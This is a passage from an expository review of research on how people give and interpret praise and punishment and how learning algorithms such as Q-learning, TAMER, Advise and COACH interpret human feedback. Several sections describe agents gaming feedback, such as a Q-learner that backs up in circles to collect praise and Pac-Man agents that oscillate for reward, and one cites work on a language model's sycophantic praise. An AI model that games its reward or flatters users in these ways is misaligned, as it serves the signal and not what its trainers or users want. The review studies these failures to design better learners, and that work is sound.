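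The dog trainers in this study were given a label for their dog's ability, which may have encouraged them to judge the dog by that label. But MacGlashan and colleagues note that behavior analysts deliberately teach the same habit. The analysts advise trainers to praise an action less as the learner adopts it, to praise larger improvements more, and to reward a halfway-good action at first but punish it once the learner can do better.

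### Cobot's users

The longest record of people training a learner outside a laboratory comes from LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users chatted in the rooms of an imaginary mansion. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a software agent that spent most of its time in the living room. Every few minutes, it chose one of nine actions, such as bringing up sports or politics, introducing two users to each other, commenting on how quiet the room was, or saying nothing. Users could reward or punish it with special commands. Cobot also treated some of their ordinary gestures as feedback, counting a hug as a small reward and a spank as a small punishment.

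Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions of this kind and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Most people soon lost interest. 218 of them gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. One user, whom the researchers call User M, gave 594 of the rewards and punishments, nearly a fifth of the total.

Isbell and colleagues argue that Cobot got better over the five months, at least for the people who had trained it most, even though its average reward fell. In most applications of reinforcement learning, falling reward would mean that the agent was getting worse. User M liked "roll calls," a local word game in which someone names a complaint and everyone who shares it joins in. Cobot learned to choose roll calls 99 percent of the time for User M. User S, who gave feedback 69 times, preferred remarks about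 the mood of the room, and Cobot learned to choose those 38 percent of the time for User S, compared with 11 percent by chance. Its behavior shifted toward each person's taste when they came in and back again when they left. Both users still gave less feedback over time.

Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. Satisfied users see no need to keep rewarding an agent that already does what they want, or to punish an occasional mistake. Users also get bored, and a trick that once amused them may later irritate them. The records of Users M and S fit the first explanation well, but nobody interviewed them, and they could have tired of pressing the buttons while still enjoying the roll calls. The data can't separate these causes the way the change of sign did for the dogs.

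Cobot's design avoided some of these difficulties. The agent learned separate preferences for each user and blended those of the people present, so User M's enthusiasm didn't determine what everyone else heard. It could also learn that a preference depended on circumstances. User O, for example, seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had already been several, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. Cobot could account for such changes in feedback by keeping track of recent events.

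For most users, however, Cobot ended up choosing almost at random. Some had given too little feedback to reveal a preference, and others may not have had a consistent one. Cobot also applied some feedback to the wrong action. It answered questions as well as starting conversations, and if somebody rewarded it for a good answer, it credited whatever it had last done on its own initiative. Isbell and colleagues had no control group, and they point out that nobody could repeat the experiment with the same community. But no researcher told LambdaMOO's users what to teach, so their feedback shows how sparse and uneven such training can be when people do it for their own reasons.

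### How well teachers read a learner

To grade on improvement, teachers need to know how good the learner already is, which they can judge only from its behavior. Participants in the dog experiments judged ability well. After each day, they rated the dog's ability and how much it had improved. In the 2019 analysis of the eight-day experiment, the average correlation between their ratings of ability and the dog's programmed ability was 0.95. For improvement from one day to the next, it was only 0.44. The 2015 paper had reported 0.85 for improvement in the same experiment, but the longer version with 41 new people gave 0.49, so the lower figure is probably more reliable.

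In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people recordings of two simulated robots in training. One had to clean up dirt without breaking any vases, and the other had to push a box of medication across a table to a patient. Each person watched clips from the early, middle and late stages of learning, estimated how much of the task the robot had learned, and described what they thought was going on. Their estimates rose as the robots improved. They also noticed that the cleaning robot was ahead at first and that the box-pushing robot overtook it.

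Observers were much less accurate about how the robots learned. They wrote about what the robots wanted, remembered and had worked out. In an earlier round of interviews with nine people, some thought an agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. In the larger study, Hilpert and colleagues sorted the answers into 1,105 statements. Observers explicitly attributed machine learning or reinforcement learning to the robot in only eight cases, even though everyone had read a short introduction to reinforcement learning and a description of the rewards.

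One investigator did most of the sorting, and the participants only watched, so the study can't show how such beliefs affect teaching. But it suggests one reason people kept praising the dogs that exploited them. They could see that the dog wasn't getting home, but if they thought it was trying to understand them, they would blame its understanding rather than the payoffs.

### Punishment without harm

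Praise takes little effort to give and may please the learner whatever the teacher intends. Punishment allows a clearer test of whether feedback works only as an incentive, because a punishment can communicate a message without hurting the learner. If punishment works only as an incentive, a harmless punishment should have no effect.

*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on how people view punishment. In the first, participants expected harmless punishments that carried a message to be as effective as harmful ones. In the second, they systematically preferred harmless punishments to harmful ones in some situations. In the third, they readily looked for a punishment's message and worked out what it was. In the fourth, they expected a punishment to teach more when its meaning was easier to infer. An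 earlier conference abstract, *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?* (2020), calls punishments "costless" when they do not harm the person punished.

These results are hard to explain if people think punishment deters bad behavior only by harming the person punished, because a harmless punishment would then have no effect. However, the first and last experiments measured what people expect punishment to do, and those expectations could be wrong. For example, a parent may be confident that a disappointed look will stop a child from jumping on the bed, but the child may do it again an hour later. Harmless punishments like this may also work because people expect harmful ones to follow.

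Experiments with money have tested whether people will punish less harshly to get a message across. In *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, a preregistered study with 1,959 participants, Molnar and colleagues distinguished three things a punisher might care about: the payoffs, the offender's suffering, and whether the offender understands the reason for it. According to *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas*, people were willing to choose a milder punishment for an unfair partner if the partner would also read why their bonus had shrunk. Ho and colleagues cite related work in which people who had punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed they had understood the message.

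This is better evidence than a stated expectation because the participants made real choices. But people in such one-off encounters never meet their partner again, so they have little to gain from changing the partner's behavior. They may want the offender to understand for their own satisfaction. A learner therefore can't assume that punishment meant to be understood is also meant to teach, since it may express only anger.

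Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, measured how observers interpret an authority's punishment of someone else. According to MIT's *Learning from punishment*, participants read about imaginary societies and rated how wrong the punished act was and how just, selfish and biased the authority was, both before and after learning of the punishment. Their conclusions depended on their prior beliefs. Observers who trust the authority can infer that the act was worse than they had thought, while those who distrust it can infer that the authority is unfair. Radkani and colleagues modeled these inferences and found that both conclusions can be rational, because each observer is looking for the most likely explanation of the same event.

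People who are punished also have to interpret what the punishment means. *Punishment: one tool, many uses* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019) reports that participants in experimental games do not typically become more cooperative after being punished, and suggests that their response depends on the motive they attribute to the punisher. A player who loses money to a punisher may take this as a reminder to play fair or as a rival's attempt to get ahead.

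## Experiments on how people respond to praise and criticism

People who receive praise or punishment have to work out what it means, but they may also simply like or dislike it. Psychologists have studied whether the value of these outcomes is fixed or depends on what a person is trying to achieve. Their clearest experiments use pictures and points, because a single instruction can turn a meaningless picture into a goal. Research on praise itself is older and much larger, but it mostly measures whether praise makes people work harder or perform better, and seldom varies what they want.

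### Pictures as rewards

In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2022) had people learn by trial and error which options led to a desired outcome. The outcome was either a point or an abstract image that the experimenters had just labeled as the goal. People learned from the images even though they had never seen them before and so couldn't have associated them with food or money. Brain scans showed reward-like signals in circuits that use dopamine, and these signals were more reliable when the prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep instructions in mind, had responded strongly to the goal beforehand.

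The participants probably wanted to do well in the experiment and merely learned from the image when they had. That doesn't give the image a fixed worth, because the same picture would have meant failure with a different label.

In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems for goal achievement*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) investigated why people learned less efficiently from images than from points, using their task of matching three keys to six pictures. The goal image changed on every trial for one group of 90 people and stayed the same throughout for another group of 93. When earning points, both groups chose correctly 79 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. With goal images, accuracy was 65 percent when the image kept changing and 76 percent when it didn't.

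Most of the gap therefore seems to come from having to take in a new goal each time. Participants had to press an extra key whenever they got the outcome they wanted, and they rarely made mistakes, so forgetting the goal altogether was not the main problem. But a small gap remained even with a fixed image, and people rated getting the image as slightly less rewarding than getting a point (3.41 against 3.60 on a five-point scale).

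Molinaro and Collins compared possible causes by fitting versions of the temporal-difference rule, without its term for later rewards:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

Here $Q$ is the learner's estimate of how good a key is for a picture. People could learn less from goal images because the learning rate $\alpha$ is lower or because the outcome's worth $r$ is lower. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 1 with points, and there is no forgetting, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.88 over three correct presses. Halving $\alpha$ gives 0.25, 0.44 and 0.58, but the estimate still approaches 1 with more presses. Lowering $r$ to 0.8 instead gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and the estimate never exceeds 0.8.

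When the image kept changing, the best model had a learning rate that was on average 0.09 lower for images than for points. A model in which each image was worth 0.71 of a point did almost as well, so it is hard to tell whether people learned more slowly from images or valued them less. When the image stayed the same, the best model used one learning rate for both, and the image was worth 0.94 of a point on average, though for some people it was worth more than a point.

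Before the experiment, participants had no preference between the fixed goal image and its "nongoal" partner. By the end, they liked the goal image 0.65 points more on the five-point scale. If praise works the same way, a learner who at first wants it only as a sign of success could come to like it for its own sake.

### Reward function compression

Molinaro and Collins think people gradually replace a remembered goal with a simple rule for recognizing success, a process they call reward function compression. At first, people compare each outcome with the goal image, which they hold in working memory, the small store for information in current use. With experience, they may need only a rule such as "purple is good." The rule moves to long-term memory, which frees working memory for learning which key to press. A chess novice may begin by remembering particular winning positions and later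 just try to control the center of the board.

In the first of six experiments, 54 people worked through blocks of trials with one, two, three or four different goal images. Only one goal applied on any trial, but accuracy fell as the number of goals in the block rose. People still recognized the current goal equally well in all the blocks.

The extra images may have interfered with each other, so the second experiment used eight figures in every block and changed only how easily people could sort them. The figures differed in shape, color and fill. In easy blocks, one feature was enough to identify the goals. For example, every filled figure might be a goal. In hard blocks, the goals might be a filled orange diamond, a filled green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle, which people could identify only by checking all three features. The 51 participants learned the keys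 better in the easy blocks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 percentage points for the difference.

Participants also recognized the goals more accurately in the easy blocks, which could partly explain this result. Molinaro and Collins found that the advantage remained after they statistically controlled for recognition mistakes. People who responded to rewards faster also learned better, as the theory predicts, although this correlation doesn't show that speed caused the learning. The remaining experiments tested rival explanations, such as the idea that people can assign worth to a goal without mental effort. How the brain forms the rule is still unknown.

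Praise should have an advantage over fractals, since adults need no instruction to take "good" as a sign of success. But people should do worse when they have to give a familiar signal a new meaning. Pan, Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *When 0 is good*, tested this with points. They told 90 people that the goal was "+1" in some blocks and "+0" in others. Accuracy was 83 percent when people pursued "+1" and 77 percent when they pursued "+0", and the gap narrowed with practice. People can evidently reverse even a signal with a strong prior meaning, with a modest loss of accuracy.

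People can use a signal without valuing it. Pan and colleagues' best model of their participants' choices included no learning from reward. It combined working memory with a habit process that strengthens the tendency to press a key for a given picture each time the person presses it, even if the key is wrong. The habit process explained why people repeated their mistakes. In such a model, "+0" can serve mainly as information that a key was right, which the person then remembers. Accuracy in these tasks is therefore good evidence that people interpret outcomes according to their goals, but the evidence that they also value the outcomes comes mostly from the ratings and brain signals.

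### The same outcome among different alternatives

A dollar feels better when the alternative was nothing than when it was ten dollars. A common explanation is that people rescale each outcome to the range on offer. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, suggest instead that people want to pick the best option and get an extra, internal reward when they succeed. The two accounts give an outcome $r$ the following subjective worth:

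$$\text{range account: } \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}} \qquad\qquad \text{goal account: } \omega g + (1-\omega)\,r$$

In the goal account, $g$ is 1 if the person got the best option available and 0 otherwise, and $\omega$ is the weight the person gives to reaching the goal.

Molinaro and Collins compared the accounts on seven data sets. In the largest, collected by Bavard and colleagues, 800 people learned about options in fixed pairs and later chose between options from different pairs. One option gave 10 points a quarter of the time, for an average of 2.5. Another gave 1 point three-quarters of the time, for an average of 0.75. When offered these two, people chose the one with the higher average only 42 percent of the time. That option had been the worse one in its original pair, so by the goal account, choosing it had usually felt like a failure.

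Both accounts can explain this mistake, but their predictions differ for middling outcomes. Suppose three options pay 14, 50 and 86 points. Under the range account, they are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. Under the goal account, with points divided by 100 and $\omega$ set to 0.56, the average in the large data set, they are worth 0.06, 0.22 and 0.94. The middle option is close to the worst because both fail to reach the goal. The goal account described people's choices better in a preregistered experiment with options of these sizes, in a replication and in a control version.

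The experimenters neither assigned nor measured these participants' goals, so the goals are inferred from their choices. This makes the evidence weaker than that from an experiment with labeled goals, but it covers the more usual case in which people set their own goals. The formula also allows an outcome's worth to depend only partly on the goal. The rest, $(1-\omega)\,r$, stays the same whatever the person wants.

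### Feedback that makes people do worse

The effects of praise and criticism vary a great deal, though research rarely estimates what they are worth to the learner. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, which would put a typical person who received it ahead of about two-thirds of those who didn't. But it made performance worse in more than a third of cases (38 percent, according to the book *Performance Management*).

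Chance alone can't explain so many failures. The effect sizes were based on an average of about 39 observations each. If the true effect were always 0.41, and each study split 39 people evenly between feedback and no feedback, only about one result in ten would be negative.

Kluger and DeNisi also found no evidence that news of success and news of failure differ in their average effect. Whether feedback is positive or negative therefore does little to predict whether it will help. Praise could still act as a reward and criticism as a punishment, because a learner could improve equally by seeking one and avoiding the other. Kluger and DeNisi theorize that feedback becomes less effective as it draws attention away from the task and toward the self. Their analysis covers many kinds of performance information, including plain scores, so it is only indirect evidence about praise.

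### Sincerity

*The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation* (Henderlong and Lepper, 2002) argues against treating praise simply as reinforcement. Behaviorists define a positive reinforcer as anything that makes a behavior more frequent. If praise is a reinforcer by definition, it can never fail, and any praise that seems to fail must have been the wrong kind. Henderlong and Lepper think praise fails often enough that its failures need a better explanation.

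These experiments focus on intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something because it is enjoyable. A 1999 meta-analysis by Deci and colleagues found that verbal rewards increased the interest that both children and college students reported, but only the college students chose to spend more time on the activity afterward. In another study, children who heard somewhat controlling praise for solving word-search puzzles were later less interested in the puzzles than children who heard nothing. Observational studies are harder to interpret. Mothers who praised their four-year-olds more for kind behavior had children who behaved less kindly, but perhaps the mothers gave more praise because those children needed more encouragement.

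Henderlong and Lepper suggest that praise helps only if the learner thinks it is sincere. Sweeping praise is easy to doubt; a child whose parent calls her an angel, for example, may remember the cookies she stole earlier. Henderlong and Lepper acknowledge that researchers had hardly tested directly whether praise has to seem sincere to help, and that young children may not notice insincerity. Until about third grade, children tend to take deceptive or ironic remarks at face value.

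Later work suggests that children can judge praise at a younger age than this, at least when they have seen what the teacher praised before. In 2018, Mika Asaba, Hyowon Gweon and colleagues showed preschoolers one teacher who praised only good work and another who praised everything. When the children couldn't see a piece of work, they relied more on the selective teacher's praise. They could do this just by noticing that the other teacher also praised bad work, without guessing at anyone's motives.

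*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which praise from computers affected people's mood and trust even when they recognized it as insincere. A learner who valued praise only for its information should be unmoved by praise that carries none, so this is some of the better evidence that part of the value of praise doesn't depend on the information it carries. It doesn't show that this part is innate or the same for everyone, since people may have learned to enjoy praise over years in which it was usually informative.

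### What praise implies about ability

Sincere praise can also be discouraging. In a 1986 experiment by Meyer and colleagues, which Henderlong and Lepper describe, two people took a test of their ability and then worked on a related task. Two "teachers" working for the experimenters knew the test results. Both learners solved the task, but the teachers praised one warmly and told the other only that the solution was right. The praised learners typically concluded that they had done badly on the earlier test, and felt worse, while the others concluded that they had done well.

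This is a sensible inference if teachers grade on improvement, as many dog trainers do. If their praise matches the advantage, $A = Q - V$, a learner who knows how good the action was can work out what the teacher expected:

$$V = Q - A$$

The more praise a learner gets for the same solution, the less the teacher must have expected. Suppose a correct solution is worth 1, and praise equals that value minus what the teacher expected. Praise of 0.7 then implies that the teacher expected 0.3, while a faint reaction of 0.1 implies an expectation of 0.9.

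Vennemeyer and colleagues use a similar difference, the quality of a user's contribution minus the user's expected ability, to decide when a language model's praise is excessive. Congratulating a mathematics professor for adding five and five is flattery, though the same praise can be appropriate for a child.

Younger children don't make Meyer's inference. When children aged 4 to 12 watched videos of two equally successful students, the younger ones thought the praised student was more able, while the older ones thought the praised student was less able. Before about third grade, children tend to believe that effort and ability go together. Older children see effort as a way to make up for lack of ability, so praise for an easy task suggests to them that the student found it hard.

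Henderlong and Lepper doubt that this experiment resembles ordinary classrooms, where two pupils are seldom alone with a teacher who reacts differently to equal performances. A pupil who is alone when praised can't compare the teacher's reaction with how a classmate was treated. The experiment still shows that the same praise can be bad news, depending on what the learner thinks the teacher expects. It doesn't show that praise is worth less to people with different goals, because all the participants presumably wanted to be good at the task.

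### Immediate reward or long-term success

Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava (2023), in *Fostering Human Learning in Sequential Decision-Making*, tested more directly whether learners treat feedback as a reward. Participants solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which they move disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They practiced on ten puzzles with four disks, then tried five harder puzzles with five. An AI that had learned the best solution gave some participants feedback on whether a move had brought them closer to it.

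The researchers compared four models of what players do with feedback $\hat H$. Players might ignore it when choosing moves, or rely on it alone. They might add it to the reward for the move or to the long-term value of the move:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + k\hat H(s,a) \qquad \text{or} \qquad Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + k\hat H(s,a)$$

The first formula treats feedback as reward, and the second treats it as information about value. Gupta and colleagues conclude that people take feedback as a sign of long-term success. Feedback also helped people learn and transfer their skills, whereas intermediate goals alone did not help significantly.

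This supports the view that people treat praise as information about actions, but Gupta and colleagues point out that the second formula makes the same predictions as a model in which feedback nudges the player toward a move without changing any belief about its value. The task also gave players little temptation to collect praise. If feedback is proportional to the change in a position's value, the feedback for making a move and for undoing it roughly cancels out, as in potential-based shaping. So the experiment can't show whether people would go around in circles for praise, as the reward maximizers did in the virtual garden.

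### Learners with different goals

A few lines of research compare learners who want different things. Ayelet Fishbach, Tal Eyal and Stacey Finkelstein argued in 2010 that people can interpret positive feedback in two ways. They may take it as a sign of commitment, that the goal is worthwhile and they can reach it, and so work harder. Or they may take it as a sign that they have made enough progress for now, and ease off. Criticism discourages people who are unsure of their commitment, but spurs on those who take it as a sign that they are falling behind.

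The theory predicts that experts will want more criticism than beginners, since they usually no longer wonder whether to continue. In a 2012 study by Finkelstein and Fishbach, students in advanced French classes were more interested than beginners in an instructor who would point out their mistakes. But advanced students differ from beginners in other ways. They make fewer mistakes, for instance, so each correction may be more useful to them.

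DePasque Swanson and Tricomi (2014), in *Goals and task difficulty expectations modulate striatal responses to feedback*, cite work by Cianci and colleagues in which criticism helped people more when they were trying to learn than when they were trying to demonstrate their ability. This is close to what goal-dependent valuation predicts, since a mistake is useful to someone who wants to learn but embarrassing to someone who wants to impress. However, the result concerns how much criticism helped, and people can benefit from criticism without disliking it any less.

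DePasque Swanson and Tricomi had 20 adults sort alien-like figures into families while in a brain scanner. Green ticks marked correct answers and red crosses marked errors. The researchers labeled each block "EASY" or "HARD," regardless of its real difficulty. On the blocks that were actually easier, people did better when the label said "HARD." The benefit was larger for those who said they wanted to outperform others (a correlation of 0.52), perhaps because they saw success on a hard task as a better way to stand out.

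Everyone saw the same ticks and crosses, so this design comes close to varying goals while holding feedback constant. But the researchers measured goals with a questionnaire instead of assigning them. With only 20 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Most participants also said afterward that they had suspected the labels were wrong.

Feedback can also change a learner's goals. In a 1973 experiment by Lepper and colleagues, preschoolers who drew pictures to earn a promised reward later showed less interest in drawing than children who received the same reward as a surprise or received nothing. Henderlong and Lepper suggest that praise children expect could have a similar effect, because a child who draws to win approval may conclude that approval is why she draws. If so, researchers can't always measure the value of praise separately from the goal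 that is supposed to determine it.

### Approval and reward in the brain

Brain scans offer some evidence that praise has a fixed worth. In a 2008 study by Keise Izuma and colleagues, participants won money in a gambling task and also learned what strangers supposedly thought of them. Winnings and good impressions activated overlapping areas of the striatum, a deep brain region central to learning from reward. Approval could therefore be a basic reward like food, as Byrnes's hypothesis of an innate Approval Reward suggests.

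But McDougle and colleagues found that goal images, whose value comes entirely from an instruction, also produce reward-like signals in these circuits. Finding the same kind of signal after praise therefore doesn't show where the praise got its value. The signals for goal images and points aren't always identical. Molinaro and Collins note that the signals for images were not statistically significant in one part of the striatum, although a comparison across the whole brain found no difference between images and points.

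*A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews evidence that the brain's response to food weakens as people become full. This is compatible with innate rewards, since evolution could have built in the dependence on hunger. A 2019 study by Frömer and colleagues, which Pan and colleagues describe, is harder to explain with innate rewards. It found that brain areas that usually respond to valuable things responded strongly to outcomes that fit a person's current task, even when these outcomes conflicted with what the person found rewarding.

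Striatal activity could also reflect good news rather than pleasure in being praised. In DePasque Swanson and Tricomi's experiment, the striatum responded more to ticks than to crosses, even though ticks earned no extra money. Learning that strangers think well of you is also news, and it may matter for many goals, such as making friends or finding work. Scanning people as they hear approval once, without varying their goals, can't separate these possibilities.

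### The same words with different goals

Few experiments have changed what learners want while keeping the words of praise the same. The "+0" experiment suggests how to do it. Someone the participants have met could record the word "good." The participants could then learn which keys go with which pictures under three sets of instructions. In one block, they would try to hear "good" as often as possible. In another, they would try to switch on a lamp, which the word has nothing to do with. In the third, the speaker would play a judge with terrible taste, and participants would try to find the answers the judge dislikes.

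A version of Molinaro and Collins's formula gives predictions for each block. Let $g$ be 1 when praise signals success, 0 when it is irrelevant and −1 when it signals failure, and let praise have a fixed worth of 1 apart from any goal. The total worth is then $\omega g + (1 - \omega)$:

| Weight on the goal ($\omega$) | Praise signals success | Praise is irrelevant | Praise signals failure |
|---|---|---|---|
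| 0 (worth is fixed) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 (mixed) | 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 1 (worth depends on the goal) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Accuracy alone wouldn't show whether praise has any worth apart from the assigned goal, because someone who treats "good" purely as information could do well in all three blocks. In the lamp block, if two keys switch on the lamp equally often but only one also produces "good," a consistent preference for that key would show that it does. Participants could also rate how pleasant each "good" was, to show whether the word becomes unpleasant when it signals failure. A neutral word in the same voice would provide a baseline for the confusion that any reversal causes.

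A study of about 90 people, the number Pan and colleagues analyzed, would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two blocks. A harder problem is that participants may follow every instruction because they want to please the experimenter, so someone who earns the judge's disapproval may still be enjoying the experimenter's approval. The researchers could reduce this problem by letting participants choose their own goals and run the session in private. They could also vary the speaker, since "good" from a teacher the participant admires may keep its value in the lamp block even if the same word from a stranger does not.

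## Learning algorithms that read the same feedback in different ways

People can take "good" as a reward on one occasion and as advice on another, but a learning algorithm interprets every signal by the same rule, which its designers choose in advance. Two robots with different algorithms can therefore learn different things from the same praise.

Suppose a robot starts each trip at a doorway, one step from a junction. From the junction it can reach its dock through the corridor or the side passage, which ends the trip, or it can back up to the doorway. Its trainer presses a button once for "good" and twice for "very good." After five visits to the junction, the record looks like this:

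| Place | Action | Presses |
|---|---|---|
| Doorway | Forward to the junction (five times) | 1 each time |
| Junction | Back up (once) | 0 |
| Junction | Side passage (once) | 2 |
| Junction | Corridor (three times) | 2, then 1, then 1 |

The trainer wants the robot to use the corridor. The side passage earned two presses because it was a big improvement on backing up. The trainer gradually praised the corridor less as the robot got used to taking it, which often happens when people train virtual dogs.

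Four algorithms learn from this record. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learner, uses the presses as rewards. TAMER predicts how many presses each action will bring. Advise counts each signal as a vote that the action was right, and COACH takes the presses to be the action's advantage. They do the following when they next reach the junction:

| Learner | Estimates at the junction | Next move |
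|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Back up 4.74, side passage 2, corridor 1.33 | Backs up |
| TAMER | Side passage 2, corridor 1.33, back up 0 | Takes the side passage |
| Advise | Corridor 99%, side passage 1%, back up under 1% | Takes the corridor |
| COACH | Corridor 66%, side passage 21%, back up 13% | Usually takes the corridor |

### Q-learning

Q-learning estimates the value of each action with a version of the temporal-difference rule. When the feedback $f$ takes the place of the reward, the rule is

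$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,f + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,].$$

The term with $\max$ is the value of the best action in the next situation. The robot reaches the estimates in the table by going over the record repeatedly until they stop changing, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The trainer never praised backing up, but it creates a positive reward cycle again because it lets the robot step forward for another press. Repeating this cycle forever is worth 4.74 from the junction, while either route to the dock ends the praise.

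Treating feedback as reward sometimes works. MacGlashan and colleagues mention that it worked for training the controller of a prosthetic arm, and it also worked for some of the people who trained Cobot in its chat room. Neither task involved praise for steps toward a goal that ended the praise when the agent reached it.

### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe TAMER as a model of the trainer. They suppose that the trainer has an internal function $H(s,a)$, which says how much praise or criticism an action deserves. The algorithm fits an estimate $\hat H$ to the trainer's signals, in the way a program might learn to predict house prices from past sales, and then picks the action with the highest prediction:

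$$a = \arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

TAMER considers only the next action, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already taken its later consequences into account. A chess program that gets a reward only for winning has to work out which of its moves deserved the credit. A person watching the game can object to a blunder right away, because they can foresee its consequences. A learner that added later praise to that person's judgment would count those consequences twice.

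The short horizon also removes the cycle. The Q-learner assigns value to backing up only because of the press that follows, and TAMER gives backing up no credit for that press. But if the trainer praises every step onto a path, whichever way the robot is going, TAMER predicts equal praise for going forward and going back, so it has no basis for choosing between them. This is a practical problem, because 16 of 39 people in the garden experiment gave roughly this kind of feedback.

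Like any short-sighted learner, TAMER needs the trainer to judge every step. It can't plan, so if someone blocks the corridor, the robot can't work out that the side passage leads to the same place and has to rely on whatever praise it has received for going that way. Knox and Stone later built a version that looks ahead, but MacGlashan and colleagues point out that it needs a model of the environment and special treatment of the end of a task.

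Knox and Stone compared TAMER with ordinary reinforcement learning on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. Agents trained by 19 people did much better at first, but many of the agents that learned from a programmed reward overtook them as training continued. Knox and Stone conclude that human feedback is rich in information but flawed, while the programmed reward gives little information but is correct by definition.

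They therefore tried eight ways of combining the two, including adding $\hat H$ to the reward, adding it to the value estimates, and using it only when the agent chooses an action. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) reports that the two methods that most consistently did best affected only the choice of action. One added the predicted praise to an action's value when the agent was choosing, and the other let TAMER choose some of the actions. This is fairly direct evidence that feedback is more useful as guidance about actions than as extra reward, at least when an agent also has a reward of its own.

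### Praise that lowers an estimate

TAMER's choice of the side passage in the table shows another weakness. The corridor received four presses in total and the side passage only two, but TAMER predicts the size of the next signal, so it compares averages. Each single press for the corridor was praise, but it lowered the prediction because the robot had learned to predict two presses.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced the same effect on a physical robot, a wheeled TurtleBot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still when it saw a pink ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first used many rapid presses, which added up to a large signal, to reward it for staying near the ball. They then trained it to approach the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it started moving forward.

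Suppose, for illustration, that the robot predicts a reward of 4 for staying and 3 for moving. If the learning rate is 0.5 and the trainer gives staying a 1, the prediction for staying falls to 2.5, below the prediction for moving. To prevent this, the trainer would have to keep praising familiar behavior as enthusiastically as on the first day.

### Advise

Griffith and colleagues argue that when a person says "that's right," converting the words into a number such as +1 or +100 is arbitrary. Their algorithm, Advise, keeps the labels as they are and calculates how likely each action is to be correct. Let $C$ be the probability that a label is correct, and let $\Delta$ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is

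$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

If the trainer is correct nine times in ten and an action has two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is $0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01)$, or about 0.99. Only the difference matters, so 12 "right" labels and 10 "wrong" ones give the same result as two "right" labels alone. If the trainer is correct only 55 percent of the time, reaching 0.99 takes a difference of 23. At 50 percent, the labels carry no information.

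The junction table uses a version of the formula for tasks with exactly one right action in each situation, where a vote for one action also counts against the others. The corridor has three votes and the side passage has one. With $C = 0.9$, each extra vote multiplies the odds by nine, so the corridor's two extra votes put the odds at 81 to 1 in its favor.

Advise normally works alongside a reinforcement learner that has its own reward, and multiplies the learner's action probabilities by those it infers from the trainer's labels. Suppose the robot's experience gives the side passage a 70 percent chance of being the better route, while the trainer's labels give the corridor a 90 percent chance. The products are $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$ for the side passage and $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$ for the corridor, so the robot takes the corridor with probability $0.27 / (0.07 + 0.27)$, or about 79 percent.

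Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a program as the trainer. They scored each method by its improvement over a learner without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible score. When the trainer labeled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while converting the labels into extra reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the trainer labeled half of the actions and was right 80 percent of the time, Advise still led in Frogger, with 0.22 against 0.05. In Pac-Man, however, it scored 0.13, while adding the feedback to an action's value when choosing what to do scored 0.25.

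Extra reward could also trap Frogger agents in endless loops when feedback was rare or unreliable, so Griffith and colleagues had to make the reward for a "right" label very small. In Pac-Man, extra reward led the agent to move back and forth between two squares until a ghost chased it away.

The simulated trainer made only the kind of mistakes that Advise assumes. Its feedback was based on the right action, and random errors changed some of it before it reached the agent. Real trainers can make the same mistake every time. If someone says "right" whenever the robot steps backward onto the path, ten such labels will lead Advise to treat the wrong action as almost certainly correct. But *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that Cederborg and colleagues later validated the method with human trainers, so such mistakes do not always make it fail.

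### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) after finding that people's feedback depends on how the learner usually behaves. In an actor-critic algorithm, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. COACH replaces the critic's estimate with the trainer's feedback.

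The robot's policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as a preference for each action. After action $a$ in situation $s$, the trainer gives feedback $f$, and the parameters change by

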